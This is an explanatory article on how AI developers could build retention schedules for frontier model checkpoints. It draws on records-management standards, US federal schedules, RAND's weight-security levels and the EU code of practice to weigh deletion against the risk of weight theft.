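# Retention schedules for frontier AI model checkpoints

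## What checkpoints and retention schedules are

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model at one point in its training. Companies that train large language models save checkpoints at intervals so that a run that crashes can resume near where it stopped. A long run can produce a great many of them. A retention schedule is an older tool, from records management. It is a table that lists how long an organisation keeps each kind of material, what event starts that period, and what final action follows, such as destruction. Government agencies and universities use retention schedules for invoices, contracts and correspondence.

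Developers need retention schedules for checkpoints because each stored copy is one more place from which someone could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission. A schedule would specify which checkpoints a developer keeps, for how long, who may destroy them and what proof remains. No AI company appears to have published one for its most capable ("frontier") models, so anyone writing one has to draw on standards and government examples written for other material.

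### Why training runs save checkpoints

Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, a little at each step, for weeks or months. The current values are held in the working memory of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) and are lost if the machines go down. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, reports that the main training run for Meta's Llama 3 took about 54 days on some 16,000 GPUs. With that many machines running for that long, something will break. *DataStates-LLM* (2024) cites an Alibaba paper that put the failure rate of resource-intensive training jobs at 43.4%.

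Engineers periodically write the whole state of a training run to disk. After a crash, they reload the latest save and repeat only the steps since then. Frequent saving slows training, however. *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that checkpointing can account for 12% of total training time in large runs, and as much as 43% in bad cases.

Checkpoints have uses besides crash recovery. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses across its training platform. A large model's checkpoint is stored in pieces, and a job that runs on a different number of GPUs has to divide it again, which is called resharding. Over six months, the platform resharded checkpoints 1,870 times to resume pre-training (the long first stage, on bulk data), 13,080 times to move a model into another stage or configuration,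 and 19,844 times to run evaluations. The first number understates recovery, because a restart on an unchanged set of machines needs no resharding. Even so, evaluation and later training clearly use stored checkpoints often. *DataStates-LLM* adds three more reasons to save checkpoints: studying how a model's abilities develop, testing alternatives without disturbing a live product, and switching between versions that have diverged under training on human feedback.

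Each of these reasons for keeping a checkpoint stops applying at a different time, so a schedule has to sort checkpoints by purpose before setting retention periods.

Routine engineering also creates more copies of a checkpoint, where a copy is one stored instance in one place. Before ByteDance built its new system, separate jobs would download a checkpoint, reshard it and upload the result as a new set of files. Each set fitted only one arrangement of GPUs, so other jobs could not freely reuse it. Wan and colleagues note that this took extra storage. Users could also choose where to save their checkpoints, from local disks for debugging to large shared file systems for formal runs. A company in that position needs a checkpoint register, a list of every checkpoint and all its copies, before it can claim to have deleted a checkpoint.

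### What is in a checkpoint, and how large it is

Wan and colleagues list what must be saved for training to resume from a checkpoint. The GPUs supply the model's parameters, or weights, and the working values of the optimizer, the rule that turns each step's error signal into changes to the weights. Ordinary memory supplies the state of the program that feeds in training data and of the random number generator, along with the step count and the learning-rate schedule. A full-state checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer's values, while a weights-only checkpoint holds just the weights, which are enough to run the model.

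The optimizer's share is large. Adam and its variant AdamW are the de facto standard, according to *Gefen* (2026), a paper on optimizer design. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient (how the error changes as that parameter moves) and a second running average *v* of the gradient squared. In the simplified form that Sun and colleagues give, each update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - lr \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

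where *W* is the weight, *lr* the learning rate and *ε* a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a checkpoint leaves out *m* and *v*, the restarted run can suffer large spikes or noisy updates.

Training also usually keeps two copies of the weights. The heavy arithmetic uses a 16-bit copy because it is faster, while a 32-bit "master" copy receives the updates, some of which are too small to register in 16 bits.

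From this one can work out a size rule. Duan and colleagues give 980 GB as the checkpoint size for a model with 70 billion parameters. Dividing one by the other gives 14 bytes per parameter, and the components add up to exactly that:

| Component | Precision | Bytes per parameter | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for running the model | 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master weights | 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
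| Running average of the gradient (*m*) | 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Running average of its square (*v*) | 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Full-state checkpoint | | 14 | 980 GB |

The survey gives only the total, so the breakdown is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Sun and colleagues estimate that a full save takes at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which again gives 14 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) counts 16 bytes per parameter in memory during training. Two of those are gradients, which don't need to be saved because the next step recomputes them, so 14 remain.

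A weights-only checkpoint of the same model at 16-bit precision includes only the first row, which is 140 GB, or one seventh of the full state. At the same number of bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take up about 9.4 TB for each full save and 1.3 TB for the weights.

Both rates vary with precision and the choice of optimizer. Adam's two averages take 8 bytes per parameter in 32-bit form, but *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) puts them at 4 bytes in 16-bit form and 2 bytes in 8-bit. Muon, another optimizer, keeps only one average. For a model of about 6.7 billion parameters, *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) gives 13.5 GB of optimizer state for Muon and 27 GB for Adam. *M+Adam* (2026) describes a method that can work without 32-bit master weights, so that weights and optimizer values together take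 7 or 8 bytes per parameter. Weights alone take 1 byte per parameter at 8-bit precision and 4 at 32-bit. The rates also depend on the training software and whether it stores master weights separately, according to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026). The figures of 14 and 2 bytes per parameter are reasonable first guesses, but a developer drawing up a schedule would do better to measure its own files.

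Checkpoint storage grows quickly even for small models. In one test, Sun and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical text for a single pass. Saving every 100 steps produced about 1.8 TB of checkpoints. At 14 bytes per parameter, that is roughly sixteen full saves of 112 GB each.

According to Sun and colleagues, each GPU writes its own piece of the optimizer state, while the weights typically go into a single consolidated file so that the model is ready to run at any time. Deleting the optimizer files turns a full-state checkpoint into a weights-only one and frees most of the space, but it leaves the weights, which a thief could run.

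A partly deleted checkpoint may still be usable if the missing layers can be taken from another checkpoint saved shortly before or after it. The *LLMTailor* tool builds a working checkpoint from pieces of others. In one test, it combined the odd-numbered layers from one save with the even-numbered layers from the next, then resumed training from the result. A 7-billion-parameter model finished with the same training loss as the uninterrupted run (1.58) and nearly the same score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test (72.89 compared with 73.14). The models were small and the training runs short, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

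### Records management in the ISO standard

The principal international standard for records management is ISO 15489-1, which the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2001 and revised in 2016. ISO (2016) defines a record as information that an organisation or person creates, receives and maintains as evidence and as an asset, whether to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. Any set of information, in any format, can serve as a record, so a checkpoint can be one, though whether to treat it as one is a separate decision.

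On this account, information becomes good evidence through its metadata, which describes what the record is, who created it and when, where it is kept, and what people have done to it since. ISO treats a record without metadata as lacking authority. It also says organisations should manage the metadata as a record in its own right, with a retention period set by the same analysis. For checkpoints, this would allow a company to keep a register entry longer than the files it describes, so that someone could still look up what the company once held and when it was disposed of.

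In ISO's usage, disposition means carrying out any decision to retain, destroy or transfer records, so keeping a file on purpose counts as disposition too. A disposition authority is the instrument that defines which of these actions the organisation has authorised for which records. A retention schedule is one form of disposition authority. Destruction means eliminating or deleting a record "beyond any possible reconstruction". Removing a checkpoint from a directory while a backup survives would not meet this definition, and the odd-and-even-layers experiment suggests that leaving half the layers intact might not meet it either.

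The work runs in a sequence, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Appraisal. The organisation examines its activities to determine which records it needs to create and how long it needs to keep them.
2. Classification. It sorts records, or the activities that produce them, into categories under a consistent set of rules.
3. Retention. It fixes how long each category stays and writes the decision into a disposition authority.
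4. Disposition. It carries the decision out when the time comes.

Under ISO's principles, organizations base decisions about records on an analysis and risk assessment of the business activity in its legal, regulatory and social setting. An appraisal of a checkpoint should therefore consider the risk of theft as well as the reasons for keeping it. ISO expects organizations to repeat the analysis because needs change. Appraising checkpoints once would hardly be enough, because a model that poses little danger this year may have a much more capable successor next year.

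### What a schedule entry must contain

The 2016 standard sets out only general principles. The detail on disposition is in ISO/TS 7538, *Functional requirements for disposition of records*, published in August 2024. It lists ten principles that an organisation has to follow: legality, authority, accountability, informed decision-making, justification, planning, timeliness, security, "by design" and sustainability.

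Some of these are unsurprising, such as obeying the law and destroying things securely so that their content does not leak. Four matter more for checkpoints. Authority means that top management, or someone it has delegated, authorises disposition, so having delete permissions does not entitle an engineer to use them. More important records need higher-level approval. Justification applies to the retention period as well as to the final action, so keeping a checkpoint because "we might want it some day" would need defending just as destroying it would. Timeliness means acting when the retention period ends. "By design" means building disposition into systems and processes from their first stages. For example, the code that saves a checkpoint in a training system could require the job to supply a purpose and an expiry date before it writes the file.

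ISO also lists nine things that an entry in a disposition authority typically defines. The least familiar is the disposition trigger, the event that starts the retention period or sets off the final action. A six-year retention period, for example, can't be applied unless the entry defines when it starts.

When several retention authorities cover the same record, the organisation must keep it until the longest of their periods ends. This is a sensible precaution for tax files, but for checkpoints it also prolongs the risk of theft. If three teams claim a checkpoint for three different purposes, it must be kept for the longest of the three periods and could be stolen throughout. Whoever assigns the purposes therefore in effect decides how long the checkpoint is exposed.

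Organisations must also keep superseded versions of their authorities. Otherwise nobody could later show that a past deletion was allowed under the rules in force at the time.

### A complete entry for invoices and contracts

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 1.1* (2014), which covers the financial records of US federal agencies, shows how the parts fit together. Its item 010 deals with the paperwork of buying things and paying for them. Here it is as updated in 2020, set against ISO's nine parts:

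| Part of an entry | What item 010 provides |
|---|---|
| Records covered | Records of procurement, paying bills, collecting debts and accounting, including contracts, purchase orders, invoices and leases |
| Status | Temporary; the official record in the office of record |
| Legal references | 28 U.S. Code 2401(a) |
| Other authorities | Item 011 for all other copies; separate schedules for grant administration and financial planning |
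| Trigger | Final payment or cancellation |
| Retention period | 6 years, or longer if business use requires it |
| Disposition action | Destroy |
| Due diligence | Offer records from before 1933 to the National Archives first; exclude accounts of American Indians; check whether the Comptroller General has required longer retention |
| Roles | Accountable officers maintain many of the files; no named official for the destruction |

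The form fits the ISO list only loosely in places, as expected, since it is a decade older. The six years are deliberate. The statute in the third row gives people six years to bring most civil claims against the United States, and an agency would want to keep its paperwork for as long as somebody could sue over it.

Item 011 covers copies held for reference or administration, which are destroyed as soon as business use ends. The official record is kept for six years. A checkpoint schedule could make the same distinction, letting a developer keep one well-guarded copy for a long time and delete the rest early.

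Triggers need to be defined carefully, even for invoices. The US Department of Energy's version of the schedule (DOE, 2026) specifies that "final payment" includes the paperwork that closes the contract. It requires records of research subawards and technology-transfer agreements to be kept for 20 years after final payment. The University of Oregon also keeps purchasing and invoice records for six years, but counts from the close of the fiscal year, so the retention period for the same kind of document ends on a different date.

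A retention period can also be either a minimum or a fixed limit, and the number alone doesn't show which. The National Archives lets agencies keep these records beyond six years if business use requires it. DOE removed that allowance from its version in July 2026 and told its staff to follow the period listed. For invoices the difference is mostly a matter of tidiness, but a checkpoint schedule with only minimum periods would do little to reduce the number of copies a thief could reach.

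Some schedules give the reason for a retention period in the entry itself. Buffalo State, a college in New York, keeps general correspondence on fiscal matters for three fiscal years. According to its schedule, this preserves supporting material for audits and lets staff discard obsolete files on a three-year cycle. A two-sentence explanation is enough for a later reader to check whether the reason still holds.

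Neither ISO document sets retention periods, so an AI developer that adopted both would still have to decide for itself how long to keep each checkpoint. Both are voluntary, and the 2024 specification says private organisations can develop disposition authorities from their own business needs and the regulations that apply to them. The British edition of the standard, BSI's *BS ISO 15489-1* (2016), states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

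## How much security is gained by keeping fewer copies

Each copy of a checkpoint that a developer deletes leaves a thief one fewer to target. Deleting copies can remove most of the risk of theft or none of it, depending on where those copies were stored and what else the thief could reach.

### RAND's advice on storing weights

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists, about how to stop the theft of model weights. It recommends that developers centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of systems that they monitor and control access to. RAND calls this critical because many other protections depend on it.

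RAND's recommendations come in five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

| Level | Attackers | Where the weights may be | Limits on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres | The company trusts employees to keep weights on its own systems |
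| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Servers only, never laptops | Every copy must meet the storage rules; the company blocks copies that don't, or regularly searches for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A small number of centrally managed locations | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy; at most 20 people can make one |
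| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Physically separate setups, each of which may hold a copy | As SL3, plus hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices | As SL4, with at most 50 GB a month leaving the isolated network |

Although RAND calls for centralising copies at SL2, its detailed SL2 rules accept that researchers may have made untracked copies on the internal network. RAND restricts the number of copies only from SL3 upward. A company may then keep separate copies for training, research and production, but researchers can't make more at will.

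RAND's descriptions of the security levels and the detailed rules behind them don't call for deleting old checkpoints. RAND writes about "the weights" and copies of them, without separate rules for the current model and earlier saves. At SL2, it tells companies to shred printed work documents, but it has no similar rule for expired checkpoints. SL3 creates some indirect pressure to delete, because a company approves a fixed number of copies in advance and would presumably have to remove one to make room for another.

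All of this is expert judgement, and RAND presents it as guidance to adapt rather than as a standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, so the advice to centralise is better supported than the stricter rules further down the table.

### What the EU code and later work added

The European AI Office published its final Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Signing the code is voluntary and helps developers show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs assumed when drafting it that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

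Under the chapter, signatories undertake to account for all copies of unreleased model parameters through "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". A signatory may use another method if that method achieves the same accountability and the signatory justifies the change to the AI Office. The registry is narrower than a checkpoint register because it need not record why the company kept each checkpoint, who owns it or when it expires.

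Other measures in the chapter resemble RAND's, and it cites RAND's work as guidance that companies can compare their own security against. Signatories must encrypt stored parameters, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and review who has access at least every six months. The chapter sets no maximum number of copies and no deletion date, but it requires signatories to protect a model until they publish its parameters for download or securely delete them. A company that keeps an old model must therefore secure it until an open model surpasses its capabilities, which gives the company a modest reason to delete it.

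*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a sequel to RAND's framework, covers the techniques and design know-how used to make weights rather than the weights themselves. A developer can centralise weights because they are files, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. The paper identifies 44 ways an adversary could get hold of it. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalisation, which means keeping the complete picture in fewer places and sharing it with fewer people. Deleting checkpoints would help with this only slightly.

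### The arithmetic of separate locations

Suppose a developer keeps a checkpoint in *n* locations, and thieves have a probability *p* of breaching each one in a given year. A single location gets through the year with probability 1 − *p*. If breaches are independent of one another, all *n* locations get through with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one breach is whatever remains:

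$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At *p* = 2%, the yearly chance of theft is 2% with one location, 5.9% with three and 18.3% with ten. A developer that went from ten locations to three would cut its risk by about two thirds.

The 2% is only an illustration, because too few leaks are known to support a real estimate. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked. The proportional saving depends less on this guess. With *p* at 1% or 4%, going from ten locations to three still removes roughly two thirds of the risk.

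Over *t* years, the exponent becomes *n* × *t*, so keeping a checkpoint in ten places for one year carries the same risk as keeping it in one place for ten years. The chance of at least one breach over three years is 45% with ten locations and 17% with three. Shortening the retention period therefore reduces the risk in the same way as keeping fewer copies.

Storage locations are not equally secure. If a developer keeps copies in two well-guarded locations, each with a 1% yearly risk of theft, and on a neglected research server with a 10% risk, the combined yearly risk is 11.8%. Deleting the copy on the research server lowers that to 2.0%, while deleting one of the well-guarded copies lowers it only to 10.9%. RAND likewise warns that a thief can still take the weights from a less secure extra copy, however comprehensive the rest of the company's security is. A developer with time to clean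 up only one location should start with the least secure one, even if it holds only a single checkpoint.

A developer can't keep a commercial model in only one or a few locations, because customers expect it to be available at all times and serving many of them at once takes many running copies. Suppose the finished model is stored in ten locations, each with a 2% yearly risk of theft, and an archive with the same risk holds an eleventh copy. Deleting the archive copy lowers the yearly risk of at least one theft from 19.9% to 18.3%. The reduction is proportionally larger for an unreleased model, because there are fewer other copies to steal.

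### Many files behind one set of credentials

The formula assumes that a thief has to break into each location separately, which is often untrue. If one administrator account gives access to all ten locations, a thief who takes over that account can reach all ten copies. If that were the only way in, the risk would be the same with ten locations as with one.

Deleting checkpoints improves security least when they are all in one store. Suppose a storage system holds 200 checkpoints, all accessible with the same credentials, and has a 2% yearly chance of a break-in. If the developer deletes 190 of them, the chance of a break-in is still 2%, and a thief still gets the best of the ten that remain. The deletion saves a lot of disk space but hardly reduces the risk of theft.

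Most companies probably sit somewhere in between, with separate locations that share some weaknesses. To allow for this, let *q* be the yearly chance that an attacker gains something that opens every location at once, such as a top-level account:

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)(1 - p)^n$$

With *p* still at 2%, and *q* at an equally illustrative 5%, the results are as follows.

| Locations | Fully separate | With a shared weakness (*q* = 5%) |
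|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 22.4% |

Going from ten locations to three now removes about half of the risk instead of two thirds. The risk can't fall below 5% while that account can reach even one copy, so a developer already down to three locations would gain more by securing the account than by deleting another copy.

Credentials are only one weakness that copies can share. RAND notes that well-resourced attackers look for flaws in widely used software because they can use the same flaw against many targets. A company that runs the same storage software everywhere exposes all its copies to the same flaw. An insider with legitimate access to several locations could also compromise more than one copy, and so could a simple mistake. RAND cites a 2023 news report that Microsoft AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data,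 about the size of four full-state checkpoints of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3.

Deletion within one store can still help indirectly, if it lets the developer take away people's access. Once last year's checkpoints are gone, the developer can withdraw the permissions researchers needed to reach them. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code against the weights, even through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. The experts disagreed sharply about access limits. Some argued that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A developer could also give each purpose class its own credentials. Storing classes on the same hardware would then be a little more like storing them in separate locations, and deleting a whole class would close off one way in.

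Fewer copies also make limits on outgoing data more effective. At SL4, RAND would cap the data leaving each protected setup each year at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. Ten setups holding the same weights could then together release up to half of them in a year. RAND warns that for some model designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

### Which checkpoints a thief would want

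Someone who breaks into a store of many checkpoints doesn't need all of them, and the most obvious target is the final one. Weights are valuable because they contain the results of everything the developer spent on training. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. A checkpoint from the first week of a run reflects only that week's spending.

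Late checkpoints from one run are also close substitutes for each other. The odd-and-even-layers experiment used a small model, but it suggests that deleting the second-to-last checkpoint while keeping the final one would barely reduce what a thief could gain.

Checkpoints from before safety training, the stage at which a developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, are valuable to a thief because they may be nearly as capable as the released model and have none of its refusals. Developers have a good reason to keep them, which is to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Under the European Commission's chapter, evaluators get access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model if one exists. The chapter requires signatories to take account of the security risk of this access and generally to use outside evaluators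 as well as internal ones, so many people may have access to the most sensitive version.

How much more a thief gains from an earlier version without safeguards depends on how hard it is to strip them from the finished model. The Commission lists a model's vulnerability to the removal of its guardrails as a separate source of risk, and RAND argues that anyone who holds the weights can misuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. If removing the refusals takes little effort, the earlier version saves a thief only that effort. It becomes much more valuable if developers find ways to make safety training hard to undo, and the case for keeping it in one place, under its own credentials, then gets stronger.

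Full-state checkpoints let a thief carry on training where the developer stopped. That matters much more to a rival company or a government with many GPUs than to a criminal group, which would probably just want to run the model. A well-equipped thief could also train further from the weights alone, though the restart would be rough. The rest of the file may be more revealing than it looks, because it can include the learning-rate schedule and other details of how the developer ran the training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights alone can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them.

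A full-state checkpoint is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights, but the extra size doesn't make the weights harder to steal, because a thief can leave the optimizer's values behind and compress the rest. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will take only 4 bits per weight, since models still work reasonably well at that precision. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, that is about 336 GB, compared with 9.4 TB for the full save.

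The size difference between a full-state checkpoint and compressed weights matters when setting limits on outgoing data. For SL3, RAND suggests, among other measures, limiting output to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. A developer that mistakenly used its full-state file as the baseline would allow 94 GB a year, which is 28% of the compressed model. RAND recommends a large safety margin for reasons like this. Converting a full-state checkpoint to weights-only mostly protects against thieves who could afford to continue the training.

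### Whether old checkpoints lose their value

One argument for worrying less about old checkpoints is that nobody needs to steal a model once an equally good one is free to download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. The European Commission's chapter follows similar reasoning and exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model the public can download.

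Stealing an old checkpoint also saves a rival less as training algorithms improve. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing power.

For ordinary capabilities this seems broadly right, but counting from a model's release may understate how long its checkpoint stays ahead of open models. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in April. If open models match it four months after release, in August, the January checkpoint will have been ahead of them for seven months. If the developer never releases the model, there is no release date to count from.

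The argument also weakens the security case for deleting old checkpoints. At a 2% yearly risk, a single copy has about a 1.2% chance of being stolen in its first seven months and about a 4% chance over two years. Most of the two-year risk therefore falls after open models have caught up, when a theft would do the least harm. A developer that deletes every ordinary checkpoint at 24 months frees storage, but the period when a theft would do the most harm has already passed. Deleting surplus copies in the first weeks, or never making them, improves security more.

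The argument does not hold for dangerous capabilities. A four-month lag describes models in general, but a thief may want a single skill, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Open models could match a checkpoint on most tests and remain well behind it on that skill. Their developers may even keep them behind on purpose. The Commission's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data and not releasing a model's parameters for public download, and its chapter encourages methods that reduce biological risks while keeping useful biomedical abilities. If other developers take these precautions, an old checkpoint with the dangerous skill could remain the easiest source of it for longer.

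Even a four-month lead is ample time to misuse a stolen model, and the developer can't recall it. The Commission counts speed and irreversibility among the features of the risks it is concerned with, meaning that harm can happen faster than anyone can respond and some of it can't be undone.

The exemption in the Commission's chapter compares a model's overall capabilities with those of an open model, so a company would have to decide how to treat a checkpoint that is weaker than an open model at nearly everything but stronger at one dangerous skill. The cautious course is to compare the two on that skill, and either delete the checkpoint or keep guarding it until an open model can match it.

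## Deciding what the schedule covers and sorting checkpoints by purpose

Before setting retention periods, a developer has to decide which files its schedule covers. Records managers usually begin by asking whether something is a record, because an organisation's deletion rules often apply only to records.

### Whether a checkpoint is a record

A checkpoint can easily pass ISO's broad test for a record, but the test in US federal law is narrower. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (AC 11.2026) explains how the federal test applies to AI. Fischer (2026), the acting Chief Records Officer for the US Government, sent it to agency records officers on 21 August 2026.

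Under the Act, information is a federal record only if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and preserves it, or has good reason to, as evidence of what the agency did or for the value of the data. The National Archives tells agencies to consider circumstances such as whether staff relied on the material for a decision, circulated it or built it into an agency system. Answers to a research query are probably not records if nobody uses them.

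The memo's rule for models is simpler. Its list of likely federal records includes "Algorithms, models, or code related to AI use written by or for the agency". Commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT are not records unless the agency modifies them so much that the coding becomes unique. A commercial model that an agency has fine-tuned on its own files might therefore become a record, but this is a guess because the memo doesn't mention weights or checkpoints. The rule probably affects few agencies so far. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports more than 3.4 million federal AI users in May 2026 and attributes part of the growth to government-wide deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

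Once a model is a federal record, the agency may destroy it only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The memo matches most kinds of AI paperwork to existing general schedules, which any agency can use. One item covers in-house software, including algorithms, and another covers design and testing records. No general schedule yet covers records related to AI training, including data that an agency manages separately only for training. The National Archives is considering an update, and in the meantime agencies can propose their own schedules.

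That gap may include checkpoints as well as data, though the memo does not settle this. An agency could file a checkpoint as in-house software, but it could just as reasonably call it a record of training, and then no general schedule would let the agency delete it.

None of this binds a private company that trains its own models. The Act applies to federal agencies, and Fischer limits the guidance to the Act, not security, privacy or the disclosure of documents in lawsuits. A company that builds a model for an agency under contract is in a different position, because the memo treats software that a contractor creates for an agency as a federal record. For other companies, the federal categories are useful mainly as an example of sorting AI material by how long it is needed.

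### Why "intermediary" is a poor fit for most checkpoints

The memo points agencies to two categories of short-lived records. A transitory record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it when the need ends. An intermediary record is used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

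The memo abbreviates the rule it relies on for intermediary records. The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) requires such a record to exist for the "sole purpose" of creating a later one, and it excludes anything an agency needs to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". A mid-training checkpoint sounds intermediary because it is a stage on the way to the finished model, but it must also meet these conditions. The agency destroys an intermediary record when the final version exists or when business use ends, whichever is later.

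Most checkpoints fail the sole-purpose condition because engineers save them in case the training run crashes. Unless it does, training continues from the values in GPU memory, and the finished model doesn't come from any saved file. By contrast, nearly all the examples in the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) are records that staff used to make a later one, such as rough calculations, spreadsheets merged into a final document, and recordings of meetings that have since been transcribed. When engineers do load a checkpoint, it is often for a purpose other than resuming training. In ByteDance's figures, evaluation accounted for more than ten times as many resharding jobs as resuming pre-training did.

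The condition about decisions excludes more checkpoints. If a developer tests a checkpoint and then delays a release because of the result, the checkpoint is evidence for that decision. The National Archives excludes early versions from the intermediary category when they contain comments or annotations that show decision-making and the final record doesn't capture them. Weights have no annotations, but the same reasoning applies, because later training changes the model, so the finished version can't show how the tested one behaved.

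An automatic save that nobody tests fits the transitory category better. That category covers records that are needed only briefly and have no role in decisions, whether or not a later record is made from them. The Department of Energy (2025) has made the category stricter for its own staff by replacing the open-ended instruction with "Destroy when 180 days old". A deletion script can apply a rule like that without anyone judging whether the need has ended.

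Two checkpoint files of the same size and format, saved an hour apart by the same run, can belong in different categories if someone tested only one of them. A schedule that sorted checkpoints by size, age or model name would not separate them.

The simplest schedule covers every checkpoint and every copy, so a private developer doesn't need to settle which checkpoints are records before writing it. The National Archives' *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025) recommends that agencies also list non-records, give them retention periods and include them in the same manual as records. The case for this is stronger with checkpoints than with paperwork, because a stolen checkpoint does the same harm whether or not it was declared a record.

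### Building the checkpoint register

In federal practice, agencies inventory their records before they write a schedule. The National Archives describes the inventory as a profile of groups of records (what they are, who uses them, and where they are kept), not a list of every document. A group-level profile is enough for records like invoices, but a checkpoint register has to list each checkpoint and each copy, because a thief needs only one copy. The schedule itself can still cover groups, with one line for each class.

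No standard prescribes what a checkpoint register should contain. The fields below are an example based on federal inventory questions and on what training engineers already record.

| Field | What goes in it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The training job that wrote the checkpoint | Groups saves that share a reason |
| Step | How far training had got | Shows how much training a thief would gain |
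| Parent | The checkpoint the job loaded when it started, or "none" | Traces every descendant of a model |
| Hash | A fingerprint computed from the files | Identifies a copy under any name |
| Class | One of the five purposes defined below | Fixes the retention period |
| Owner | A named person | Gives someone to ask before deletion |
| Locations | Every place that holds a copy, including backups | Lets a deletion reach all of them |
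| Expiry | A date, or an event that sets one | Starts the final action |

The EU code's registry of devices and locations would fill one of these eight fields.

A common choice for the hash is SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number that changes if a single bit of the file changes. A full save consists of many files, so the register would hold one hash calculated over the list of their individual hashes. However, the same weights can be stored as different files. When ByteDance's engineers resharded a checkpoint, the new files would have had a different hash from the original, although anyone who stole either set would have had the same model. Converting the weights to a lower precision also changes the hash. Each resharding or conversion job therefore has to add the hash of its output to the register when it writes the files, because a later search for the original hash won't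 find them.

Filling in the register for checkpoints that already exist is harder. The National Archives warns that surveys rarely collect enough detail for scheduling and recommends meeting the people who create and use the records. It suggests asking about their work, since they may not realise that what they produce is a record. A researcher who says she has no checkpoints may still mention comparing last month's model with this month's, which means at least two exist. The National Archives also advises spot-checking the results and possibly repeating the inventory if there are several errors. To spot-check, a developer could scan a few storage systems for very large files and see how many are in the register. This would be worthwhile even at a company with good habits, because RAND's rules for its second security level allow for researchers having made untracked copies.

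### The five purpose classes

Records managers sort material by the kind of value it has. The National Archives distinguishes administrative value (usefulness for an agency's day-to-day business), fiscal value, legal value and archival value. Fiscal value has no obvious counterpart for checkpoints. Administrative value is too broad, because a crash-recovery save and a checkpoint from a safety test are both useful in day-to-day work but for very different lengths of time. Dropping fiscal value and splitting administrative value into three gives five classes.

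| Class | What the checkpoint is for | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restarting after a crash, or going back to a point before something went wrong | Full state, including the position in the training data and the random-number state |
| Evaluation | Measuring what the model can do and how it behaves, and repeating the measurement | Weights at the precision tested, with the test settings |
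| Research | Answering a stated question about the model or its training | Weights; full state only if the experiment resumes training |
| Legal | Meeting a law, a contract or a hold (an order that suspends destruction) | Whatever the obligation covers, unaltered |
| Archival | Keeping a lasting example of a model that mattered | Weights, plus the code and documentation needed to run them |

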